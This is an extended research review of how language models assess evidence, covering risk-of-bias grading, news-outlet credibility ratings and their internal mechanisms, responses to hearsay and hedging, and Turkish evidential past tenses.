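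Models score higher when the criteria are explicit. *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models* used an eight-item checklist on 30 observational studies, and three models matched the experts on 80.8% to 83.3% of the items. These percentages aren't directly comparable with kappa, because a model can score a high percentage by chance when one answer is common. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* reports that earlier research also found good results on checklists that depend on finding explicit statements and weaker results on RoB 2.

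*ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on the individual RoB 2 questions, using 245 trials in children that experts had assessed by hand. The best result was an F1 score of 0.71, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the full paper. F1 accounts for both missed and mistaken answers, and a perfect score is 1. Models did well on questions about randomisation, which papers often answer directly. They had more trouble with questions that required a calculation, such as how many participants had dropped out. They also often answered "no information" when the paper contained the answer. On 20 of the trials in the wider data set, two experts who used the researchers' software agreed with a kappa of only 0.40.

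### From the right passage to the right rating

A model might reach the right rating without using the relevant evidence. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this by asking ten models for a rating and a supporting passage on trials where experts had marked the sentence that justified their judgement. They counted a model's passage as correct if the words it shared with the experts' sentence made up at least 80% of all the words in either.

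Even when Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ten models, found the correct passage, it gave the wrong rating in 18.6% of cases. The worst model did so in 40.1%. The models also gave the right rating with the wrong passage in 32% to 48% of all cases. Huang and colleagues call these "blind guesses", but that is probably too harsh, because the 80% rule would reject a longer quotation or a different sentence that supports the rating just as well.

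The other test largely avoids the problem of human disagreement because it compares each model with itself. RoB 2's rules determine which rating should follow from the answers to its detailed questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's direct ratings for the five areas matched the ones implied by its own answers in 87.6% of cases, but only 45.1% of its assessments were consistent from start to finish. The second figure is much lower because all five areas have to match, and multiplying the model's five separate match rates gives 47%. Much of the loss came from one area, departures from the intended treatment, where the direct and implied ratings matched only 58.5% of the time.

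For some models, the mismatch was far more general. Qwen3 32B's direct ratings matched its own answers in only about half of cases. We would expect this if the model forms an overall impression of a trial separately from the details, perhaps from the report's wording. It could also happen if the model weighs the details sensibly but not by Cochrane's rules. Changing one detail of a trial report while keeping its tone the same would help distinguish these explanations.

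### From single trials to a body of evidence

Risk of bias is only one part of an evidence grade, and researchers have tested models much less on the whole task. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing it in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* They wrote 284 questions from the conclusions of 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 24 models the studies behind each question, as full texts or abstracts. The models had to decide whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, whether its effect was uncertain, or whether there were too few data. The most accurate model, DeepSeek V3, was right 62.4% of the time.

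Accuracy rose steadily with the GRADE rating of the evidence. The models were worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", which they tended to replace with a more definite answer. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak evidence. The pattern remained when they used a longer prompt that told the models to describe each study's design and participants and grade its evidence before answering. The models seem to identify weak evidence without this affecting their answers enough, though the researchers scored only the final answers and not the grades that the models gave along the way.

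The pattern has other possible causes. Weak evidence often comes with conflicting or incomplete results, which make any question harder. DeepSeek V3 was right in 92.5% of cases when every study individually supported the review's answer, and in 41.2% when none did. These figures partly measure the model's consistency with itself, because DeepSeek V3 also decided which answer each study supported. To isolate scepticism, researchers would need to keep the reported results the same and change only the studies' quality.

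Developers of grading tools are not yet relying on models' overall judgement. *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (2026) reviewed 20 studies and found 12 tools, more than half of them for randomised trials. Half of the tools were still experimental and required human oversight. The GRADE Working Group is building its own tool, GRADErater. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-enabled GRADE* that it applies explicit decision rules under human supervision, and that they plan to add generative AI features later. If such a tool works, it will show that software can apply the rules, but not whether a language model has learned to grade evidence by itself.

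### What a better set of claims would need

Cochrane reviews already contain claims with nearly the same wording but different evidence grades, which Tayebi Arasteh's collection almost entirely lacked. Polzak and colleagues reproduce part of a review on cholera vaccines. According to the review, two doses of the vaccine Shanchol reduce cases at one, two and five years. The evidence is graded high for one year, moderate for two and high for five. The two-year claim rests on two trials with 168,540 participants and the five-year claim on one trial with 54,519, so a rule that more participants mean a higher grade would be of little use here. Word counts would be of little use too, because the claims are worded so similarly.

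Such a collection could be large, since Polzak and colleagues started from 6,709 Cochrane publications, many of which give a rating after each main result. Human reviewers would have assigned all the grades using one scheme, and the grades would all appear in the same style of text. Researchers would have to remove the ratings and the standard phrases that reveal them, such as "may improve". They could then rewrite each claim in a confident tone and a cautious one. They should keep all claims from the same review together, in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising the review.

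Each claim should appear both alone, to test what the model has stored, and with a neutral summary of its studies, to test whether the model can judge evidence it reads. Experts should grade the same texts under the same conditions. If they can't tell the one-year and two-year claims apart without the summary, a model's failure to do so means little. To separate grade from truth, the collection should also include, at every grade, claims that later evidence has overturned, ideally from the same reviews as the claims that held up.

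Asking models which of two claims has stronger support would work better than asking for a grade. It would avoid bias towards one label, and guessing would score 50% however common each grade is. The most informative pairs would be those a lexical baseline can't order correctly. If a probe trained on other reviews could order them, even when the weaker claim had the more confident wording, that would be good evidence that the model represents a grade that doesn't depend on wording.

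## What models have stored about named sources

A model could judge a claim by who published it, without assessing the evidence behind it. Experiments on news outlets support this possibility fairly strongly. Models can rate outlets from their names alone, and their ratings roughly match those of professional raters. Changing the name above an article also changes whether models call the source credible. But a model that relies only on reputation can't tell a well-supported claim from a weak one in the same publication.

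### Ratings from a web address

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave models only the addresses of news websites and asked them to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or to answer −1 for a site they had no information about. The latest version of the paper, from 2025, covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and compares their ratings of 7,523 sites with a list that combines six sets of expert ratings.

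All nine models rated 3,077 of the sites. Their ratings of these sites had an average rank correlation of 0.50 with the experts' ratings and 0.79 with each other. Every model rated "reuters.com" above 0.9, although that address doesn't hint at the site's character, as some others may. The models must therefore have stored something about at least some outlets.

The models agree surprisingly closely with each other. If their ratings had only the expert-measured quality in common, two models that each correlated 0.50 with the experts would correlate only about 0.25 with each other (0.50 × 0.50). The models therefore share a good deal that isn't in the expert ratings. Yang and Menczer suggest that models summarise descriptions of outlets from their training text, much of which is probably the same for different developers. This fits the explanations the models generated, such as GPT-4o's description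 of Reuters as "well-established" and "widely respected". If they are right, the ratings reflect what people write about an outlet, which may differ from how often the outlet is accurate.

The models had stored less about obscure sites. Larger models more often declined to rate them, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models misidentified aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, as the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is aldf.org. However, when the models rated a site, its popularity had no clear effect on how closely their ratings matched the experts'.

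Compared with the experts, seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning American outlets over right-leaning ones by a statistically significant margin. Telling a model that it was a Democrat or a Republican usually shifted its ratings towards outlets on that side, and telling it that it was an Independent brought its ratings closest to the experts'. Since the prompt can change a model's stated rating, that rating is not a direct reading of a fixed stored value.

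### Whether models only imitate judgement

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, argue that models produce ratings like those of experts without judging anything. They collected 7,715 English-language news domains and analysed the 2,286 that had a usable homepage and a valid answer from all six of their models. The models read the text of each homepage and classified the outlet as reliable or unreliable. The researchers compared these answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites on accuracy, transparency and editorial standards.

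The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets but less often on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected 32% and 35% of the reliable outlets, respectively. Among reliable outlets, the models rejected right-leaning ones more often than others. The researchers attribute this to training text in which extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together, so that legitimate right-leaning journalism resembles both.

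Loru and colleagues conclude that the models may rely on word associations and prior knowledge instead of reasoning about content. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces checking. They give three main pieces of evidence:

- When the models listed keywords for their decisions, unreliable outlets attracted words such as "conspiracy", "trump" and "deep state", and reliable ones "local news" and "evidence-based".
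- The models did nearly as well without the homepage. Gemini's F1 score was 0.78 with only the address and 0.86 with the homepage, and GPT-4o mini's was 0.77 and 0.79.
- Models and people ranked the criteria for reliability differently. Fifty volunteers without expertise and a set of Gemini-based agents followed the same procedure for rating Italian outlets. Both put factual accuracy first, but the agents also ranked transparent ownership highly, while the volunteers cared more about professional writing and manipulative language.

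*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes language models as walks along a graph of linguistic transitions and denies that they form beliefs. An essay in Scientific American argues that a model can tell reliable claims from unreliable ones only by analogy with earlier linguistic patterns.

The evidence doesn't establish this much. The keywords are the model's own explanation of its classification, and deleting "trump" from a homepage might not change that classification. The result with addresses alone also counts against part of the argument, because a model that rates an outlet without seeing any of its text is relying on something it has stored about the outlet, as a fact-checker who recognises the name would.

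People and agents both emphasized accuracy, but a ranking of criteria can't show whether reasoning or word association produced it. Loru and colleagues attribute the emphasis to reasoning in people and to word association in models, though the comparison can be read differently. The volunteers gave more weight to style than the agents did, and their ratings showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard's on the 27 outlets that both groups assessed. The agents identified all the unreliable outlets but also rejected many reliable ones. Deciding whether a model is reasoning or associating words requires changing one cue at a time or looking inside the model.

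### The same articles under eight mastheads

Liao and Cao did both. They made images of news pages in which the same six articles, on topics such as reservoirs and telescopes, appeared under the mastheads of eight real outlets. Their main model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The score is its log-odds of "Yes" against "No" on whether the page is a credible news source. They compared the scores with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that assesses news outlets:

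| Outlet | Score with the name | Score with the logo only | MBFC factual rating (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 6.32 | 4.76 | 1.4 |
| Reuters | 5.80 | 6.00 | 0.0 |
| The Guardian | 4.42 | 4.63 | 1.8 |
| BBC | 3.91 | 5.92 | 2.1 |
| Daily Mail | 1.48 | −0.12 | 7.1 |
| Daily Mirror | 1.06 | 0.94 | 6.0 |
| The Sun | −0.66 | −0.67 | 5.0 |
| National Enquirer | −4.59 | −1.08 | 8.0 |

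The scores for pages that name an outlet span 10.91 points of log-odds. If the model could answer only "Yes" or "No", this would be the difference between a 99.8% chance of "Yes" for *The New York Times* and a 1% chance for the *National Enquirer*. The pages also differed in layout, since the four highly rated outlets always had a broadsheet layout and the other four a tabloid one. But on pages with no masthead, scores for the two layouts differed by only about 1 point, so layout explains little of the range.

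The rank correlation with MBFC's ratings is 0.88, but with only eight outlets the margin of error runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The outlets also fall into two obvious groups, and a ranking that separated the groups correctly but was random within each would score 0.76 on average. Within the lower group, the model ranks the three British tabloids in the reverse of MBFC's order. The result is good evidence that the model can tell respected outlets from tabloids, but much weaker evidence that it has a finely graded scale.

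The ranking hardly changed in Chinese and Spanish, or when screenshots of seven of the outlets' real sites replaced the artificial pages. It changed more when the researchers asked about trust. The range shrank to 3.30, and the rank correlation with the expected order fell from 1.00 to 0.48.

### How the outlet compares with the article

To see whether the content of an article could outweigh the name above it, Liao and Cao combined each outlet with their well-sourced and suspicious versions of the same facts. One version cites named people and public records, while the other has anonymous sources and sensational wording. The average scores were:

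| | Well-sourced article | Suspicious article |
|---|---|---|
| Highly rated outlets | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| Low-rated outlets | −1.00 | −4.21 |

Changing the group of outlets moves the score by about 5.8 points, and changing the article moves it by about 3.25, a ratio of 1.79 (margin of error 1.41 to 2.36). When the two conflict, the outlet determines whether the score is positive or negative. The model still had information about the sourcing, because when asked whether the article cited specific sources or records, its answer depended almost entirely on the article rather than the outlet.

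Liao and Cao call this deference to the outlet over the evidence. But the question was whether the page was a credible *news source*. One badly sourced article is a poor reason to stop calling Reuters credible, so a careful reader might also give more weight to the outlet than to the article. The ratio also depends on the examples. Without the *National Enquirer*, the difference between outlets would be smaller, and a more absurd article would increase the effect of content.

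The researchers repeated the test with other cues and models. The ratios below exceed 1 when the cue had a larger effect than the article:

| Model | Outlet's name | Web address | Author | Cited authority | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.44 | 1.93 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.79 | 1.49 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| InternVL3-2B | 1.27 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
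| InternVL3-8B | 1.64 | 1.33 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| InternVL3-14B | 1.34 | 3.13 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The outlet's name outweighed the article in five of the seven models, and its web address did so in four. The author and the cited authority never did, so the models weren't responding to just any sign of prestige. But the comparisons were unequal, because the addresses were those of *The New York Times* and InfoWars, a site notorious for conspiracy theories, while the authors were the famous reporter Bob Woodward and "a contributor". An unnamed contributor has no bad reputation, so the author had less scope to lower the score. Comparing Woodward with a writer known for fabricating stories would be a fairer test.

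### How the reputation reaches the answer

Liao and Cao's first probe could have worked by recognising names, so they trained a second one to predict the model's credibility score and tested it on an outlet that was not in the probe's training data. The second probe did best at layer 19 of 28, where it explained 79% of the variation in the scores.

Patching from a page with the *Daily Mail* masthead into one with the *National Enquirer* masthead had an effect at similar layers. It carried over 5% of the difference at layer 18, 37% at layer 19 and 85% at layer 21. In InternVL3-8B, a model from another developer, the effect began at about the same relative depth.

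The outlet's reputation starts to affect the answer at layers 19 to 21, but the model may store or retrieve it elsewhere. Patching changed only the last token, and the model could have retrieved the reputation earlier, at the masthead tokens. At these layers, differences between articles carried over about as well as differences between outlets (75% and 76%), so the model seems to combine the outlet and the article into a single assessment there.

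The researchers then looked for more specific directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of 32 active "features" out of 28,672. A high-credibility feature was active for *The New York Times*, Reuters and the BBC, and a low-credibility feature was active for the *National Enquirer*, *The Sun* and the *Daily Mirror*. Adding the low-credibility feature to *The New York Times* lowered its score by 3.63 points, while adding the high-credibility feature to the *National Enquirer* raised its score by only 1.62. Neither score crossed zero. The researchers trained the autoencoder five times from different starting points and found similar features each time.

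Finally, they added the low-credibility direction to the hidden states for the highly rated outlets. With suspicious articles, this reduced the gap between the two groups of outlets by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44, while about 75% of the article's effect remained. The direction also worked on respected outlets they had not used to find it, such as NPR, at 61% of the original strength.

This is evidence of causal use, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. The researchers steered only the highly rated outlets, and the score measures how strongly the model prefers "Yes" to "No". A direction that only made "No" more likely would also narrow the gap and leave most of the article's effect intact. Steering the model on a question where "No" means the source *is* credible would help to distinguish the two explanations.

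### Choosing between sources

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) examines whether sources' reputations affect models' choices when nobody asks about the source. The researchers gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same meaning, attributed each story to a different outlet and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the text should choose each outlet about equally often. The larger models instead strongly preferred some outlets, and these preferences were similar across models. The preferences didn't always match the rankings the models gave when asked about the outlets directly, so a model's rankings are an imperfect guide to its choices.

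The models' preferences varied by subject rather than following a single scale. When the models selected research papers, they chose those attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health and 19% of the time for computer vision. This is sensible, because a medical journal's reputation is little evidence of the quality of work on image recognition.

Recognition of the source was less dependable. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was identified by name, but only 53% when it was identified by its X handle, @apfactcheck. The model had stored a reputation but didn't reliably connect it with every form of the name. Khan and colleagues point out that impostors could exploit the reverse error, in which a model mistakes a similar name for a trusted source's.

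They also used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same news. The models had to pick one of three articles. Showing the outlets' names substantially changed the models' choices, as did swapping the names between articles. The models were more willing to choose a right-leaning article if it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling them not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

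Liao and Cao had much more success with an instruction. When they told the model to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore the outlet, the ratio of outlet to article fell from 1.79 to 0.05. The gap between outlets with suspicious articles shrank by 89%, more than twice as much as with steering. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since Khan and colleagues told the models only what to avoid, while Liao and Cao also told the model what to use. In a separate shopping test by Khan and colleagues, telling GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price raised its choice of the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70%. But the tasks and models also differed, and Liao and Cao's instruction may have made the model treat the question as being about the article's credibility instead of the outlet's.

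### Reliability or fame

Models could favour a source because it is reliable or because it is well known, but fame alone doesn't explain the results. *The Sun* and the *National Enquirer* are famous and score badly. Khan and colleagues also counted how often outlets appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. These counts therefore don't explain the models' preferences, although they don't separate praise from criticism.

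Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt compared three models' credibility ratings of 47 American and German outlets with those of experts and the public. The models' ratings agreed closely with the experts' and less closely with the public's, which would be surprising if the models had learned only how popular each outlet is.

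However, the models' ratings may reflect an outlet's reputation rather than its record. The reasons models give for their ratings resemble general descriptions of outlets, and MBFC publishes its assessments online, so a model could have learned those too. This would still be knowledge of reliability, but it would be secondhand, so it would be wrong wherever the descriptions are wrong and out of date if an outlet had since improved or declined. The fine-tuning experiments with invented newspapers suggest that models can also learn from how often a source agrees with other text. Nobody has measured how much each process contributes to the way models rate real outlets.

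Models also use cues that reveal little about a particular source's record. When Khan and colleagues replaced the names of sources with credentials, models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent papers. They used follower counts inconsistently, and some preferred sources with fewer followers. They also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave the number of years or the founding date. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models preferred governments to newspapers and newspapers to individuals. These preferences could reflect the type of source as much as anything the models had stored about a particular one.

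Some of these cues are unfair. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four models agreed less with the same statements when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China" than when it attributed them to "a person". Nationality gives no information about an individual's accuracy, so the drop in agreement is closer to a stereotype than to a judgment based on the source's reputation.

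### Why a reputation is not an evidence grade

A source's reputation still matters even when the source describes the evidence, because the description may be wrong. Suppose a respected newspaper describes trials accurately 98% of the time and a tabloid 70%, and that claims hold up 90% of the time after a large trial, 60% after a small one and 50% when the description is wrong. If the respected newspaper reports a large trial, the claim has an 89% chance of holding up, compared with 60% if it reports a small one. For the tabloid, the figures are 78% and 57%.

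A careful reader should therefore use the size of the trial to judge how strong the evidence would be if the report were accurate, and the outlet's reputation to judge how far to trust the report. A larger trial should make less difference when the tabloid reports it, because the trial may not have happened as described. Moving from the small trial to the large one raises the log-odds by about 1.7 for the respected newspaper and 1.0 for the tabloid.

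Liao and Cao found no such difference. The better-sourced articles raised the score by 3.29 points for highly rated outlets and 3.21 for the others. Reputation and sourcing seem to have affected the score separately, with the outlet's reputation not changing how much the sourcing counted. But the model was rating outlets, and its answers to questions about claims could follow a different pattern.

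None of these experiments varied the strength of a study while keeping the source and tone the same. Liao and Cao's articles differed in sourcing and style, and most of the other experiments tested names or whole articles.

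## How models respond to hearsay, hedging and citation

Even a model that has learned only the wording that goes with strong and weak evidence should choose between "found" and "reportedly" much as people do. Its answers should also change when a prompt adds a hedge, a citation or "someone said". Experiments only partly support this. Most models respond to evidential phrasing, but often weakly, and the response can depend on how researchers ask the question. In some cases the phrasing changes the confidence a model states but not its answer.

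### Citations and tone on real web pages

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) uses yes-or-no questions on which real web pages disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The model received one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and had to answer using only these texts. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer it supported. Each passage was paired with at least five opposing passages, and each pair appeared in both orders because models can favour a passage for its position.

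The researchers then had a language model edit the "yes" passages, one feature at a time. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with the control, adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral either left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. Making the passage more relevant to the question raised the win rate substantially, even when the only change was to add an opening sentence saying the text was about the question. Among the unedited passages, similarity to the question also predicted the win rate for every model except GPT-4, while readability did not.

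When Wan and colleagues asked the models to rate each passage's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, the ratings had little correlation with the win rates, so they did not reliably indicate which passages had influenced the models' answers.

The models weren't necessarily wrong to ignore the added references. The edit changed the text but not the research behind it, and the models couldn't look the references up, so a careful reader might also have given them little weight. The result counts against the idea that models are swayed by anything that looks scholarly, but it doesn't show that they would ignore a real difference in evidence.

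The models were also early ones, such as Llama 2 and the first Claude Instant. The passages came without web addresses or dates, and later experiments with named outlets have shown that a source's name can matter a great deal. Newer studies also collect probabilities from models, which can reveal effects too small to change a "yes" to a "no".

### From "you learned" to "someone said"

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave current models the same information either as a fact or as hearsay. Each item has a short scene, a hypothesis about it, and two further pieces of information, one making the hypothesis more likely and one making it less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes it less likely. The information followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

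In separate conversations, the model gave the hypothesis a probability with no further information (*p*₀), with the supporting information (*p*₊) and with the opposing information (*p*₋). Jhang averaged the two shifts in the expected direction:

movement = ½[(*p*₊ − *p*₀) + (*p*₀ − *p*₋)] = ½(*p*₊ − *p*₋)

If the supporting information takes a model to 75% and the opposing information to 30%, the movement is 22.5 points. Across 15 configurations (13 models, two of them run in two ways), facts produced an average movement of 16.1 to 28.9 points. Hearsay reduced this by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model, which showed no clear difference. The average shifts for five of the configurations were:

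| Model | Supporting, "you learned" | Supporting, "someone said" | Opposing, "you learned" | Opposing, "someone said" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 | +23.3 | −24.7 | −16.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | +27.9 | +24.9 | −28.7 | −23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | +24.0 | −18.6 | −13.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +17.8 | +16.1 | −17.3 | −17.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +14.4 | +4.7 | −25.6 | −25.7 |

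The 13 configurations' probabilities moved 11% to 37% less after hearsay than after a stated fact. Jhang has no human answers to compare this with and doesn't claim that the reduction is too small. A calculation suggests that it could be reasonable. If an anonymous remark is right with probability *r*, and a wrong one tells the listener nothing, hearsay should move a probability *r* times as far as a fact does. The reductions would then mean treating "someone" as right 63% to 89% of the time, which is plausible for everyday remarks about a scene.

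The pattern of these discounts is harder to justify than their size. OLMo-2 discounted supporting hearsay by two thirds and opposing hearsay not at all. GPT-6.1 Sol did roughly the reverse, discounting supporting hearsay by 10% and opposing hearsay by 33%. "Someone" is equally anonymous in both cases, so a model that treated hearsay consistently should discount both by about the same proportion. But Jhang did not test these differences for significance.

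Hearsay also made probabilities move in the wrong direction more often in all seven configurations where Jhang made the comparison. The share of wrong-way shifts rose from 16% to 22% in OLMo-2 and from 9% to 12% in GPT-6.1 Sol. Part of the increase could be noise. When Jhang repeated a question, the small models' answers differed by 8 to 10 points on average, and a small shift is more likely than a large one to go the wrong way by chance.

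Noise can't easily explain the largest reversals. In one scene with two college football players, Gemma 4 26B lowered its probability for the hypothesis from 80% to 0% after "learning" that the players were 10 years old. When "someone said" so, the probability rose to 100%. Rejecting the remark makes sense, since college players aren't 10, and it suggests that a model can weigh hearsay against what it already knows. But the remark should not have raised the probability above 80%. Jhang suggests that "someone said" may imply that the speaker doubts the claim, or that the model may reason about the act of speaking instead of what the person said.

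### How the question changes the result

Models often answer with round numbers or extremes, which can hide the effect of new information. A model that starts at 100% can't go higher, whether the supporting information is a fact or a rumour. Jhang therefore also asked for five estimates, each with a weight, and averaged them. The share of answers that were at most 5% or at least 95% fell from 42% to 5% in OLMo-2 and from 25% to 14% in GPT-6.1 Sol.

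But the five-estimate format also made some models less responsive to facts. OLMo-2's movement fell from 20.0 points to 6.3, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell only from 25.3 to 22.8 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's hardly changed. A researcher who used only this format could conclude that OLMo-2 largely ignores evidence, even though it appeared to respond about as strongly as Claude when asked the direct question.

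In Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and gpt-oss-120b, the five estimates were 7% to 9% more spread out after hearsay than after the same information stated as fact, as they should be if hearsay leaves more doubt. In a local copy of Qwen3-8B, they were 13% less spread out. For gpt-oss-120b, the spread is a clearer sign that the model responds to hearsay than its average probabilities, which hardly showed it.

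A few sentences of reasoning before the answer can change how much hearsay counts. In a small test with 30 scenes, Jhang measured how well the shifts in probability separated supporting from opposing information. Without reasoning, GPT-4.1 mini had an AUROC of 0.91 with facts and 0.82 with hearsay. With reasoning, the scores were 0.94 and 0.90, which reduced the difference from 0.09 to 0.04. For GPT-4o mini, reasoning slightly increased the difference, from 0.03 to 0.05.

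### Choosing a past tense in Turkish

In these experiments the researchers supplied the phrasing. Turkish can be used to test whether models choose it appropriately, because speakers must choose between two past-tense endings. They use *-DI* for events they saw or are sure of, as in *gitti* ("he went"), and *-mIş* for events they inferred or heard about, as in *gitmiş* (also "he went").

Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to supply the last word of sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". The news is secondhand in both, but people used *-DI* 67.7% of the time for trusted sources and 51.8% for untrusted ones, excluding the roughly 29% of answers that had neither ending. Turkish speakers therefore use the endings to show how far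 they trust a source as well as how they got the information, though the usual description covers only the second use.

The researchers then gave ten models 200 such sentences with three different prompts. The first left the answer open, the second asked for a past tense, and the third offered one word with each ending. The table gives the share of *-DI* for trusted sources minus the share for untrusted ones, in percentage points. The difference was 15.9 points for the human speakers.

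| Model | Open answer | Past tense requested | Choice of two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | +9.6 | +13.4 | +12.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned on Turkish | +6.9 | +2.2 | +16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.7 | −3.2 | +4.0 |
| Orbita-v0.1 | −14.0 | +18.1 | +7.0 |

Only Gemma-3-27B had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction with both of the first two prompts. With the third, no model's effect remained significant after correction for testing several models. Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that models don't reliably share people's sensitivity to the source.

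That is fair for most of the ten models, but the test could easily have missed a real effect. Each model completed only about 100 sentences of each kind, compared with 1,500 human responses. Gemma-2-9B's difference of 16.0 points was as large as the human one but was not significant. In the choice between two words, eight models differed in the same direction as humans, and none differed in the opposite direction. However, the first test treated three nearly identical runs of each sentence as separate observations, which makes its results look more certain than they are.

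The bigger problem was that most models preferred one ending regardless of the source. Novus-7B, for example, chose *-DI* for 99% of trusted and 98% of untrusted sources. Such a model writes grammatical Turkish, but readers can infer almost nothing about the source from its choice of ending. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the best current models may do better.

### Who is speaking, and in what vocabulary

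The effect of a phrase can also depend on who uses it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) adapts an experiment in which people from 24 countries rated deliberately meaningless statements, such as a call to explore the cosmos "as an interface between faith and empathy". They found such statements more credible from a scientist (4.34 on a seven-point scale) than from a spiritual guru (3.69).

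Guan gave the task to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each answered both as itself and in the role of a human participant. The models rated the guru as more credible in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and role, and rated the two speakers about equally in the other two. Guan then wrote equally empty statements that kept the sentence structure but used the vocabulary of physics. The guru's rating fell in all 12 combinations, by 0.40 to 4.60 points, and the scientist was rated more credible in 10.

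Guan suggests that models may have learned which speakers usually go with which vocabulary. A high credibility rating would then partly mean that the combination is familiar. Neither a fixed reputation for each speaker nor a fixed preference for scientific vocabulary can explain the ratings, because the order of the speakers changed with the vocabulary and the physics version hardly helped the scientist. It is also reasonable to trust people less outside their own field, though, and there are no human ratings of the physics statements for comparison. Guan used only two statements of each kind.

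In a second experiment, the choice between two near-synonyms affected models more than people. The models played participants who held a scientific or religious belief, and a trusted expert then described the mechanism behind it as either "unknown" or "a mystery". Real participants' confidence fell by 0.61 points for religious beliefs with either wording, and by 1.00 or 1.13 points for scientific beliefs, depending on the wording. In the models' answers, confidence in scientific beliefs fell more after "a mystery" (1.01 to 1.58 points) than after "unknown" (0.61 to 1.24). Confidence in religious beliefs barely fell after "a mystery" but fell by up to 0.63 points after "unknown".

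In a third experiment, two invented villagers forecast the level of a river, and the prompt included a log in which one was right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. Five of the six models also trusted the better forecaster more on hidden natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens were behind a fever. They gave these claims 18 to 30 points more when the better forecaster endorsed them. For spiritual causes, the difference was at most 6 points. Spiritual claims started near zero, which left little room for a difference, but in four of the five models the forecaster's record still mattered less for spiritual causes than for natural ones when the models answered as villagers who believed in spirits.

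In every model, the better forecaster's advantage on natural causes was 5 to 18 points smaller when he credited his forecasts to a river spirit than when he credited them to a marked post in the water. Because the log was the same in both cases, the difference came from a few words about how he knew. In two models, the drop was about as large when he credited intuition, so those models may have been responding to the lack of a method anyone could check.

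### Stated confidence and the answer

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, compared stronger and weaker evidence for the same correct answer to a science question. In one pair, both pieces of evidence support volcanic ash as the material that produces soils whose clay is rich in aluminium and silicon. The stronger is a peer-reviewed study from a top university, and the weaker is a blog post by a gardening enthusiast who did informal tests. Other pairs differed in level of detail, date, or whether the evidence came from an experiment or from eyewitnesses.

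They measured confidence in three ways: the probability that the model stated, the share of its answers that agreed when they repeated the question, and the probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer. Across GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, stronger evidence raised stated confidence (*p* = 0.015) and agreement (*p* = 0.038) but not token probability (*p* = 0.758). It didn't reliably make the answers more accurate. The difference between the measures was especially clear in Gemini 1.5 Flash:

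| | Credible source | Weak source |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 98.1% | 82.2% |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 97.4% | 98.6% |
| Token probability | 94.4% | 95.5% |
| Correct answers (when also stating confidence) | 86.5% | 85.5% |

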